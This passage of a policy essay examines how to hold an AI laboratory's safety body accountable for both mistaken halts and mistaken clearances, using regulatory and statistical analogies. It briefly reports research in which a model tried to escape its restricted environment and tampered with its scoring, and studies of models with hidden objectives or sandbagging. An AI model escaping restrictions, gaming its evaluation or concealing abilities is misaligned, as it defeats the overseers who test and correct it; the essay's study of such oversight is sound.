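The people who ordered the short halts of 2026 worked for companies that would profit from the models. They had reason to fear lost sales as well as accidents, though they could also expect some good publicity for being careful. An independent body inside a joint laboratory would have no sales to lose and might care much more about accidents, so these halts do not show that it would let work resume as quickly.

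Outsiders also know only about the halts that companies chose to announce, and cannot compare them with all the runs that went ahead. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its November run or can check when the company is ready to start. This may improve because, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

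The best way to find out whether a halt was mistaken would be to carry out the run anyway, somewhere safe. Anthropic did something close to this when it deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that its checks had found to be open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations, where the model could not affect real systems. The model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own scoring. Earlier and publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

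The experiment suggests that Anthropic was right to keep such environments out of training. But it trained a single model on 80 bad environments together, so it does not show how much harm a few would do among many sound ones, which is closer to the choice a reviewer usually faces.

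## Writing both errors into the mandate

A safety body's mandate sets out what it must achieve and what its members may consider. British nuclear inspectors had a mandate that did not let them consider the harm from delaying a reactor when making individual decisions. The governments behind a joint laboratory would write the safety body's mandate from scratch, and could hold the body accountable for mistaken halts as well as mistaken clearances.

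### How a mandate changes blame

A mandate can raise *f*, the blame weight on forgone benefits, by giving critics a rule to appeal to. If the members must consider what the public loses from a halt, a parliament or a member government can ask whether they did. A mandate can also lower *a*, the weight on accidents, by publicly stating an acceptable level of risk. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of an accident and the body clears a run with a 0.5% chance. If the accident happens, the members can point to the limit, and part of the blame passes to the governments that set it.

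The change in the weights has to be large. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 100, clearing the 0.5% run has an expected result of about +0.5, so it should go ahead if the only alternative is a permanent halt. Officials who expect a tenth as much blame for a forgone benefit as for an accident will halt it, because their threshold is about 0.1%. They will clear it only if the mandate raises *f* to just over half of *a*, five times its old level, so tripling *f* would not change the ruling.

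### Three mandates and one run

The table shows how three forms of mandate would deal with this run.

| Mandate | What the body weighs | What critics can hold against it | Ruling at a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | The risk of an accident | Accidents and breaches of the safety limit | Halt, unless the limit allows 0.5% |
| Safety first, benefits second | The risk, then the delay from each way of meeting the limit | Accidents, and delays that add no safety | Same limit, but the shortest delay that meets it |
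| Two-sided target | Expected harm and expected benefit together | Mistaken halts and mistaken clearances | Clearance, unless a pause would cut the risk fast enough |

A body told to consider only safety could veto every training run, because every run carries some risk. Someone therefore has to write a tolerable level of risk into the mandate, and that limit then decides most cases. The same run could be blocked under a limit of 0.1% and allowed under a limit of 1%. The benefits of AI are considered only when someone chooses the limit.

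The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes comes close to this. It would set its own numerical limits, perhaps with a lower limit for an irreversible loss of control than for a dangerous concentration of power. She expects the incentives inside such a project to favour people with less conservative views of safety. If she is right, a duty to consider benefits would add to the pressure the board already faces from the people around it to be less cautious.

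A secondary aim matters when the body can choose between remedies. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and two sets of safeguards would each bring the run down to it. If one takes 20 days and the other 60, the body would have to choose the first, which loses about 0.017 of the run's benefit instead of 0.05. If no safeguard can reach 0.1%, the body halts the run for good, and nobody can use the secondary aim to object.

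Under a two-sided target, the body would prefer clearing the run to halting it permanently, but it would still have to consider how much a pause could reduce the risk. A 60-day pause loses 0.05, so it is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 0.45%.

### The Bank of England's inflation target

The Bank of England has a two-sided inflation target. The government sets the target, now 2%, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet it. Since 1997, according to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, the Governor has had to write an open letter to the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction. In the committee's remit, HM Treasury (2024) asks the Governor to explain what the committee is doing about the miss, how long inflation should take to return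 to target, and how the committee has traded off stable inflation against stable output.

These letters have become fairly routine. In December 2025 the Governor, Andrew Bailey (2025), explained why inflation was 3.2%, and in April 2026 he wrote about a rate of 3.3%. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged Bailey's forecast that inflation would be back at 3.3% in the third quarter because the Iran war had raised energy costs. The duty also applies when inflation is too low, and in February 2015 Bailey's predecessor, Mark Carney, had to explain a rate of 0.5%.

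Comparing the euro area with Britain gives a rough test of whether the wording matters. Until 2021 the European Central Bank aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%", which many economists took to mean that it minded overshooting more than undershooting. From 2013 to 2020 inflation averaged about 0.9% in the euro area and 1.6% in Britain. This fits the idea that a central bank with a one-sided target will tend to miss in the direction it minds less, but the euro area was also recovering from a debt crisis, and the fall in the pound after the 2016 Brexit vote raised British prices.

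A safety body would find such a target harder to meet. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so everyone can see a miss in either direction. A body that cleared ten training runs a year, each with a 0.5% risk of an accident, would expect one accident in 20 years, and no statistics office publishes figures on the benefits the body has held back.

The division of labour between the Treasury and the Bank would be easier to copy. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) explains that the Treasury must renew the committee's remit regularly under the Bank of England Act 1998, and does so in a public letter. The member states of a joint laboratory could likewise publish the halt threshold, or the values of *B* and *L* behind it, and leave the decision on each run to the safety body. Ministers may not want to, because people would ask which accidents they consider acceptable if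 they published a threshold of 1%. Politicians who want to avoid blame would rather let the experts guess the threshold.

### A secondary aim for British financial regulators

Britain's two main financial regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which keeps banks and insurers financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both a secondary aim of helping the economy to grow and compete internationally, as far as their main duties allow.

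In 2025 a House of Lords committee reported that both regulators were still risk-averse. Its chair, Baroness Noakes, summed up the findings in a debate in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). The committee had heard that the regulators inundated firms with requests for information, took far too long to authorise them, and ignored the combined burden of their rules. She said it was still unclear whether the culture was changing "in a deep way". Firms have an interest in lighter rules, so their complaints alone are weak evidence of overcaution.

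Noakes also said that some firms were too frightened to say in public what they told the committee in private. The new objective gives firms a rule to cite against a regulator, but a firm may not dare to use it when the same officials will soon decide its next application. If the same fear kept a laboratory's managers quiet, a secondary aim would add little to *f*.

The regulators have become faster. In a letter to the committee, Sam Woods (2026), the PRA's outgoing head, reported that decisions on senior managers' appointments took 28 days on average, down from 62 a year earlier. He expected the first cuts in reporting requirements to save banks about £26 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of the financial sector's output. The FCA's reforms include new rules for companies that list their shares, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes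 FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026). The government called the FCA's progress "meaningful" in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

A regulator can process forms faster without accepting any more risk. Noakes called operational efficiency a "comfort blanket" and wanted the regulators to move on to the harder question of how they balance risks against opportunities.

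Another committee of the Bank of England did address that question. In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, by one percentage point to 13% of risk-weighted assets. More capital makes banking crises less likely but can make loans more expensive. The committee chose the level it thought would best support long-term growth, so it judged both mistakes, too much capital and too little, by their effect on growth. Woods attributes the cut to better measurement of risk and the smaller systemic importance of some banks, so it might well have happened without the 2023 Act.

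The FCA has repeatedly asked the government to state its risk appetite, meaning how much risk it wants the regulator to accept. Noakes's committee did not fully agree that this was the government's job, but it wanted clearer instructions. The government's strategy for the sector gave none on risk appetite, so officials still have to guess which failures ministers would forgive.

Britain had already tried a weaker version. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised banks, had to consider the country's competitive position. It supervised them lightly, several failed in the crisis of 2007–09, and Parliament dropped the requirement when it replaced the agency. Bailey, then head of the FCA, said in 2019 that the experiment had not ended well for anyone. Regulators with no such duty missed the same crisis, so the duty can't have been the only cause. Another speaker in the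 Lords debate thought regulation had since gone too far towards eliminating risk but warned, as Parallel Parliament records, that it could swing back.

### The American nuclear regulator's new mission

The United States changed the mission of its nuclear regulator, the NRC, without formally giving it a second aim. The ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, required the NRC to add to its mission statement that its work should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The commissioners approved a new statement in January 2025. The old one began with licensing and regulating, while in the new one, the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology, for the benefit of society and the environment (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*).

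The chairman, Hanson (2025), thought this changed very little. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, he pointed out that Congress had considered amending the law that made the NRC an independent regulator, but had settled for changing the mission statement. He argued that the NRC may still weigh only health and safety when it decides whether a plant gives the public adequate protection, and that it must license a plant that meets its requirements. He considered the words about benefiting society redundant because staff could not act on them, and he worried that public views of what is beneficial change quickly. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, takes a broader view in *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, describing the Act's purpose as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy.

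Hanson reads the NRC's mandate as safety-only, with a stopping point. A fellow commissioner compared adequate protection to the strike zone in baseball. He or she wrote, in a vote the NRC published, that the agency must make its safety finding once an applicant reaches the standard, "no more and no less". Staff who followed this rule would have no authority to keep asking for more, and they would never have to estimate a benefit.

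Guidance for the staff goes further than the mission statement. The NRC asks them to consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong, and to expect some mistakes, according to *Mission Alignment* (2025), its report to Congress. The agency is also revising individual performance plans and introducing indicators of timeliness, effectiveness and efficiency. These could affect an official's career more directly than any mission statement. But delay is much easier to measure than a missed danger, so a reviewer might improve the figures by being too lenient.

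President Trump then moved the NRC's mission closer to promoting nuclear power. His Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 says the mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and requires the NRC to consider the benefits to economic and national security. The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and rewrite its rules, with proposals due by February 2026 and final versions by November. Any rules finished on that schedule are too new to have a safety record.

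Critics fear for the NRC's independence. When the ADVANCE Act passed, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, warned that it would push the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum of safety. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Hanson from the commission, and Hanson said the dismissal was without cause.

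The dismissal may matter more than the wording of the mission. If commissioners think they could be fired for a slow approval, *f* can rise above *a*, and they may approve plants that do more harm than good. The NRC's guidance still requires staff to make decisions free from outside influence, but it can't stop the president from dismissing a commissioner.

### Regulators that promoted what they policed

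Governments have several times told a single agency to both promote and police an industry, and three of these agencies became notorious for being too lax.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power in the United States and licensed the plants. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core of a small model reactor. The commission issued interim standards and kept licensing plants, although some of its own experts doubted the standards were good enough. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving licensing to the new NRC and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The old commission had also licensed the Browns Ferry plant, which caught fire two months after the NRC opened.

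The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote air travel as well as make it safe. In February 1996, FAA staff suggested that the agency consider recertifying the airline ValuJet. In May, a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet plane caused a crash in Florida that killed all 110 people on board. Senior officials still vouched for the airline in the days after the crash. Congress removed the promotional duty that autumn, but said that it wanted to correct a public perception that the two duties conflicted and did not expect the agency to work differently.

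Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for less than six. The company put off building higher ones, and the regulator did not insist. After the 2011 accident, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the disaster man-made.

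These cases are a serious warning for a joint laboratory. Its safety body would work inside the organisation it polices, whereas Japan's regulator was at least separate from TEPCO. The governments that appoint the body's members would also own the laboratory and want it to succeed. Unequal blame might then be the main thing stopping the members from approving unsafe training, and a mandate that removed it could leave them as compliant as Japan's regulators were.

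The cases don't prove that the dual mandate caused the laxity, because people study these agencies after something goes wrong and overlook those that had both duties and no disaster. Taking away the promotional duty did not reliably make agencies stricter. The FAA had been without it for two decades when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In Japan, separation seems to have made the new regulator almost too cautious, given how slowly it let reactors restart.

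### Counting benefits or promoting the laboratory

A safety body can count forgone benefits by estimating what the public would lose from a halt, whoever would have supplied those benefits. This doesn't require a duty to promote the laboratory, which would make the laboratory's income, reputation and lead over rivals the body's own concern.

The two duties can lead to different rulings. Suppose a halt means that a rival releases an equally good and safe model two weeks after the laboratory would have released its own. The public loses two weeks of benefit, or about 0.012 at the rate used so far. A body that counts public benefits should therefore accept a halt that cuts the accident risk by more than 0.012 percentage points. A body with a duty to promote the laboratory would also count the laboratory's lost lead. If it valued that lead at 0.3, it would refuse any halt that cut the risk by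 less than about 0.3 points.

The line is hard to maintain in practice. Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and within a year the president had issued an order adding a duty to facilitate it. Even before that order, one commissioner had, in another vote published by the NRC, read the Act as a direction not to lose sight of nuclear energy's strategic importance. The British objective blurs the line in the law itself, because it singles out the competitiveness of the financial sector, which the two regulators police.

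An agency can also misjudge costs and benefits without any wish to promote the industry. Years before the ValuJet crash, accident investigators had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The agency declined, partly because it judged that the benefits did not justify the cost. It may have weighed the two honestly and underestimated the danger. A body overseeing AI training could easily make the same mistake, since it would know far less about accident rates in its field than the FAA knew about those in aviation.

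The Bank of England has kept the two duties apart better than the others. Its inflation target does not mention any industry's profits, and an independent statistics office determines whether the Bank has hit it. A safety body would lack that kind of outside check unless the member states created one. The staff who designed a training run would be best placed to estimate its benefit, but they would have a strong reason to exaggerate it.

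If the body must count benefits, outsiders should therefore estimate them, and member states should not be able to dismiss the body's members for an unwelcome ruling. Without these protections, a safety-only mandate with a published limit is probably better. It would stop some training runs that should go ahead, but it would give the laboratory fewer grounds for contesting a veto.

### Three sample clauses

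The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any existing proposal. The first gives a safety-only mandate a stopping point:

> The body shall clear a training run once the evidence shows that the run has less than a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and shall not demand any further reduction in that risk.

This limit is ten times too high if the harm from an accident would be a thousand times the benefit of the run. The clause also rules out some pauses that are clearly worthwhile. If 60 days of work would cut a run's risk from 0.5% to 0.3%, the public would gain four times what it lost from the delay, but the body could not require the pause.

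The second adds a secondary aim:

> Where several measures would bring a run within the safety limit, the body shall choose the one that delays the run least.

Cautious members could avoid this by finding that the quicker measures are inadequate, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong. The clause also doesn't correct a limit that is itself too strict.

The third is two-sided, with an exception for catastrophes:

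> The body shall halt a run only if the halt reduces expected harm to the public by more than it reduces expected benefit. It shall count people in all countries equally and disregard the laboratory's income, reputation and competitive position. It shall not clear any run with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing irreversible harm on a global scale.

The exception exists because the ceiling on blame would make officials too lax about the largest losses. Its threshold of 1 in 100,000 suits an accident about 100,000 times as harmful as the run is beneficial. But no current test can show that a large training run's risk is below that threshold. A strict body would therefore use the exception to halt every large run, while a lenient one could accept the laboratory's assurance that the risk is lower.

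## Reviewing performance on both errors

Member states can hold a safety body responsible for mistaken halts only if they can find out when it makes them. Comparing each ruling with what happened next would reveal some mistaken clearances, since a serious accident during a cleared run is hard to miss, but a run that never took place has no result to compare.

### What halts have in common with bail decisions

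Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It arises when the decision under review also determines which outcomes, or labels, can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls it pervasive beyond criminal justice. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

The best-known study is about bail. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether an algorithm could make these decisions better than New York City's judges. They couldn't simply test it on old cases, because when it would have released someone the judge had jailed, nobody knew how that person would have behaved.

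Researchers recovered part of the missing evidence by comparing strict and lenient judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 9 miss their court date, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 6 miss it. If the strict judge jails everyone the lenient judge would jail, plus ten more, then about three of those ten would have missed court and seven would have turned up.

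To test the algorithm, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all on record, and count the ten it rates riskiest as jailed. If only four of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with six of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm did better with the same number jailed. In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using the algorithm could reduce crime, which in their study includes missing court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

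The method works only for cases on which judges disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some offenders may be ineligible for bail, so no judge releases them and no outcome exists. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes filling this gap by assuming that a case would have ended badly if several decision-makers consistently reject it. This assumption would not help detect overcaution in a safety body, because members who all fear blame would also agree on mistaken halts.

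A laboratory could imitate the courts by setting up two panels and assigning runs to them at random. But it would learn little about accidents, which are hopefully much rarer than missed court dates. If the stricter panel halted ten more runs than the other, and each had a 1% risk of an accident, there would be only about a 10% chance of any accident among the ten matching runs that the other panel cleared. Comparing the panels would be more useful for small experiments and for frequent events, such as attempts by a model to get around its restrictions.

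Without such a check, a body that learns from its own record could become steadily stricter. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, warn that systems built on past bail decisions can create feedback loops. The same could happen to the body's members if nobody ever shows them that a halted run was safe, because each halt would then look like a success and a precedent for the next.

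### Too few accidents to count

Clearances do produce outcomes, but serious accidents should be so rare that counting them provides little evidence. Suppose the body clears 200 runs over 20 years without a serious accident. The chance of that record is 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or 82%, if the true risk is 0.1% per run, and 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13%, if it is 1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by about six to one, which is useful but far from conclusive.

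A single accident in those 200 runs would be even less informative. The chance of exactly one is 16% at the lower risk and 27% at the higher one, so it would hardly help distinguish a careful body from one whose runs were ten times as dangerous. Everyone who had signed the clearance might still lose their career over it.

### Planted cases

Reviewers can get around both obstacles by testing the body on cases whose answers they already know. They could take several models, train a dangerous flaw into some of them, and submit them all for a ruling. They could then check whether the body halted the flawed models and cleared the others.

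Two percentages summarise the results. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of flawed cases that the body halts, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound cases that it halts. A body could raise *H* to 100% by halting everything, but *F* would also rise to 100%. Signal detection theory, which Kaivanto used to find the best cut-off for a test, separates skill from caution by combining the two rates:

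*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the body tells flawed cases from sound ones, and is zero for a body that guesses. The criterion, *c*, is negative if the body leans towards halts and positive if it leans towards clearances. Both formulas assume that the apparent danger of flawed cases follows one bell curve and that of sound cases follows another of equal width.

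Suppose one body halts 95% of the flawed cases and 40% of the sound ones. Its *d*′ is 1.64 + 0.25, or about 1.9, and its *c* is about −0.7. A second body halts 80% of the flawed cases and 10% of the sound ones, so its *d*′ is about 2.1 and its *c* is about 0.2. A minister who looked only at the share of flawed cases halted would prefer the first body, although the second is slightly better at telling flawed cases from sound ones.

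The right value of *c* depends on how common dangerous runs are in practice and how much harm they do, so a negative *c* does not prove overcaution. Under the same assumptions, the best *c* is the natural logarithm of Kaivanto's factor, divided by *d*′. The table gives this value for *d*′ = 2, along with each body's expected result per 100 real runs, with *B* = 1 and *L* = 100.

| Dangerous runs | Best *c* | Body with *H* = 95%, *F* = 40% | Body with *H* = 80%, *F* = 10% |
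|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | +1.2 | +59 | +88 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | +54 | +69 |
| 1 in 20 | −0.8 | +32 | −15 |

The stricter body is better only if more than about one training run in 50 is dangerous. People who disagree about that share will still disagree about which body is overcautious, but they will know how each one behaves.

### False weapons in airport luggage

Airports have used planted cases for many years. Their X-ray systems occasionally add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, and record whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

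To check whether the scores reflected officers' ability to find real items, researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who spotted more false images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of passing rose by nearly half with each standard deviation in image score. But officers caught a larger share of the images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that an officer would find 90% of real weapons. Earlier research found that officers at one airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

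Distinguishing good officers from poor ones with modest reliability took about 100 tests per officer, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Scores rose over the four years, leaving less room for differences between officers, and by the last half-year the number needed had grown to 189. A score reliable enough to use for decisions about an individual officer, such as compulsory retraining, would have required at least 324 tests per officer in that half-year, and about four in five officers took fewer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling the data and using a large library of representative items.

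The system recorded hits but not false alarms, and a safety body would need to record both. False alarms went unrecorded because officers also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the system didn't separate these rejections from mistakes. An officer who rejected every bag would therefore have had a perfect score. Some airports reward or penalise officers based on these scores, although long queues presumably keep most officers from rejecting every bag.

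### Models with planted flaws

AI researchers have run similar tests on people who audit models. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated auditor found the same objective 13% of the time, and 42% when many copies pooled their findings.

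That study used only a flawed model, so it could measure hits but not false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included sound models. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test, and three were harmless. The team could also give the models odd but innocent habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to test whether the auditors would overreact.

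The auditors did overreact. After 160 hours, they had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. When they could also train the models, which brings out hidden abilities, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

A review of both errors should detect this pattern. These auditors had a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so they were highly suspicious but bad at finding the flaw. If they had been a safety body, critics would have called them overcautious and worried members of the public would have called them careful, but both would have missed the main problem, which was poor detection. The result comes from one team and models that colleagues had designed to fool it. Taylor and colleagues warn that they tested too few models to estimate error rates.

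A safety body would need many more cases. If it halts 8 of 20 sound models, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64%. If it halts 2 of 20, the range is 1% to 32%. These ranges overlap, so 20 models might not be enough to tell the two bodies in the table apart. With 100 sound models each and the same halt rates, the ranges would be 30% to 50% and 5% to 18%, which don't overlap. Those auditors spent 32 hours per model in the first phase. At that rate, 100 sound and 100 flawed models would take 6,400 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

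Tests would be harder to disguise here than in airport screening. An airport can add a false image to the scans of 3% of bags, but a body that rules on ten large runs a year would notice an eleventh that nobody had planned. Reviewers could use smaller models, or insert a flaw into the file of a real run and reveal it as soon as the body has ruled, before a halt delays training. Members who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. They may also halt more often if half of the planted cases are flawed, because people more easily spot things they see often.

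### Scored forecasts

Before a halt, each member could also state the probability that further tests will find the suspected fault. Reviewers could then score these forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the fault is found and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the body halts ten runs and finds the suspected fault in three. A nervous member who said 90% every time would score (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.57, where lower is better. One who said 30% every time would score 0.21, and one who said 80% for the three faulty runs and 10% for the others would score about 0.02. A member who believes the probability is 30% can expect the best score by saying 30%, so exaggerating the danger to justify a halt makes the expected score worse.

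The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of accidents. If no accident happens, a member who forecast a risk of 1% scores 0.0001 and one who forecast 0.1% scores 0.000001. The scores barely differ, although the difference between the forecasts could decide whether the run goes ahead. Members should therefore forecast more frequent events, such as whether a model will try to escape its restrictions in the next round of tests, or how long a repair will take. For cleared runs, they could also forecast whether the laboratory's monitors will record a serious breach within 90 days, which the laboratory could then check.

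### Looking for the suspected fault

Forecasts about a fault are worth scoring only if someone looks for the fault after the halt. The body would have to name the fault in advance, since a determined search of any large system will find something wrong. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 would have scored well, because the company feared weaknesses in its restricted systems and its agents found several within 11 days.

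How often the search should find a fault depends on the length of the halt. Suppose a certain kind of fault would cause an accident in 5% of the runs that have it. With *L* at 100, a permanent halt is right only if the chance that the run has the fault is above about 20%. If the body permanently halted 20 runs that each had about a 20% chance of the fault, the chance of finding no fault in any of them would be only about 1%. Twenty fruitless searches would therefore be strong evidence that the body was halting runs when the chance of a fault was much lower.

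A 60-day pause that is sure to find and repair any fault loses only 0.05 of the benefit, so it is worthwhile at a much lower chance of a fault, anything above 1%. Even a body with perfect judgement would then find nothing in most of its borderline pauses, and critics could not fairly hold that against it. They could still compare the findings with the forecasts. If members keep forecasting a 30% chance of a fault but only 3% of pauses find one, the members are exaggerating the danger, whatever the right threshold is.

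A search that finds no fault in a training run doesn't prove that the run was safe, because the tests may have missed one. Outside reviewers could repeat a random sample of the searches and examine a sample of cleared runs in the same way. Otherwise the body could learn about its mistaken clearances only from accidents and complaints.

### Judging a decision without its outcome

Even with good records, reviewers will find it hard to ignore how a case ended. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician recommended a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same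 facts in both cases. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not affect the rating, but the ratings of those seven showed the bias too.

The original experiment was small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of it online with 692 people and found a larger effect (0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations). In their version, each person saw only one outcome, as a real reviewer would, and so could not compare the answers. Even people who said outcomes should not count in judging a decision showed a clear bias.

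In another of the 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate other people's choices between gambles, or between a gamble and a sure sum, and sometimes revealed what the rejected option would have paid. On a scale from −30 to +30, a good result for the chosen option raised the rating by about 10 points, and a bad result for the rejected one raised it by about 5. People who know the forgone outcome therefore take it into account, but only about half as much as the outcome of the option chosen. After a halt, nobody knows the forgone outcome, so it can't influence the rating, and the bias affects clearances almost exclusively.

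Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is a reason to suspect a bad decision when reviewers don't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide the facts. If the safety body wants reviewers to disregard an accident, it has to keep a complete record of the test results, forecasts and reasons available when it ruled. Reviewers could then grade a mixture of halts and clearances with the outcomes removed. After a famous accident, everyone will recognise the file even without the outcome, so reviewers should grade a random sample of rulings within a few weeks of each ruling, before most of the outcomes are known.

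### Accountable for what?

Psychologists distinguish between accountability for the process, where people must justify how they reached a decision, and accountability for the outcome. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on both in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision, and whose views they don't know. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views towards it. If they learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a decision, they mostly look for ways to defend it.

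A safety body's reviewers should therefore avoid revealing whether they favour more halts or fewer. The member governments would find this difficult because they own the laboratory, so there is good reason to appoint reviewers from outside it.

Process accountability does not always improve judgement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people judged cases from several pieces of information. Accountability for the process helped when each piece could be judged separately, but not when the answer depended on how the pieces combined. Many AI dangers depend on such combinations. For example, a model's hacking ability and its internet access may each be harmless alone, but they are dangerous together.

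Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also find blind spots in the research that favours judging the process. Fingleton blamed some of the delays in British nuclear regulation on a preference for correct procedure over good results. If reviewers judge members only on procedure, members can protect themselves by asking for one more document. Reviewers would do better to judge each ruling by its reasoning and the whole body by its results on planted cases and forecasts, where there are enough outcomes for luck to even out.

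### What the rewards would encourage

Once pay or reappointment depends on a score, the members have a reason to improve the score rather than their rulings.

| Measure | How to improve it without ruling better |
|---|---|
| Accidents in cleared runs | Halt almost everything |
| Hit rate on planted cases | Halt almost everything |
| Hits and false alarms on planted cases | Learn to recognise planted cases and take less care with real ones |
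| Brier score | Forecast things that are nearly certain |
| Share of halts that find a fault | Describe the fault so vaguely that any defect counts, or halt only when it is obvious |

Reviewers can prevent some of this by choosing the forecasting questions themselves and replacing planted cases that members catch too easily.

If members receive bonuses for their performance on planted cases, the penalties for errors should depend on both the ratio of *L* to *B* and how much more common flawed cases are in the test than in reality. Suppose *L* is 100 times *B*, half of the planted cases are flawed, and one real run in 100 is dangerous. Relative to sound cases, flawed cases are then about 99 times as common in the test as in reality. This roughly cancels out the ratio of *L* to *B*, so the penalty for a missed flaw should be about the same as for a false alarm. A penalty 100 times as large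 would teach members to halt far too often. If one real run in 1,000 is dangerous, the penalty for a missed flaw should be only about a tenth of the penalty for a false alarm, which would be hard to explain to a parliament.

Reappointment is a cruder reward. Suppose that members serve for five years and clear 50 runs, each with a 0.5% risk of an accident, and that every run was worth the risk. They would have a 22% chance of at least one accident, so governments that refused to reappoint anyone after an accident would lose more than a fifth of good members to bad luck. Members who cleared only runs with a 0.1% risk would face a 5% chance. The rule would therefore reward overcaution, but only about dangers that appear before the members leave. A single long term avoids this, and Leaver's study of electricity regulators suggests that long terms also make officials less afraid of complaints.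 But the governments would then have little influence over a member who ruled badly.

Publishing the scores would let outsiders check for both kinds of mistake, but it could also increase the unequal blame that the review is supposed to correct. A headline that the body misses one dangerous model in five would attract more attention than its low rate of false alarms. The laboratory's staff could study detailed results to learn which flaws the body overlooks. Publishing both error rates together, with their margins of uncertainty and after a delay of some months, would reduce these problems but not remove them.

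### Dangers that nobody has planted

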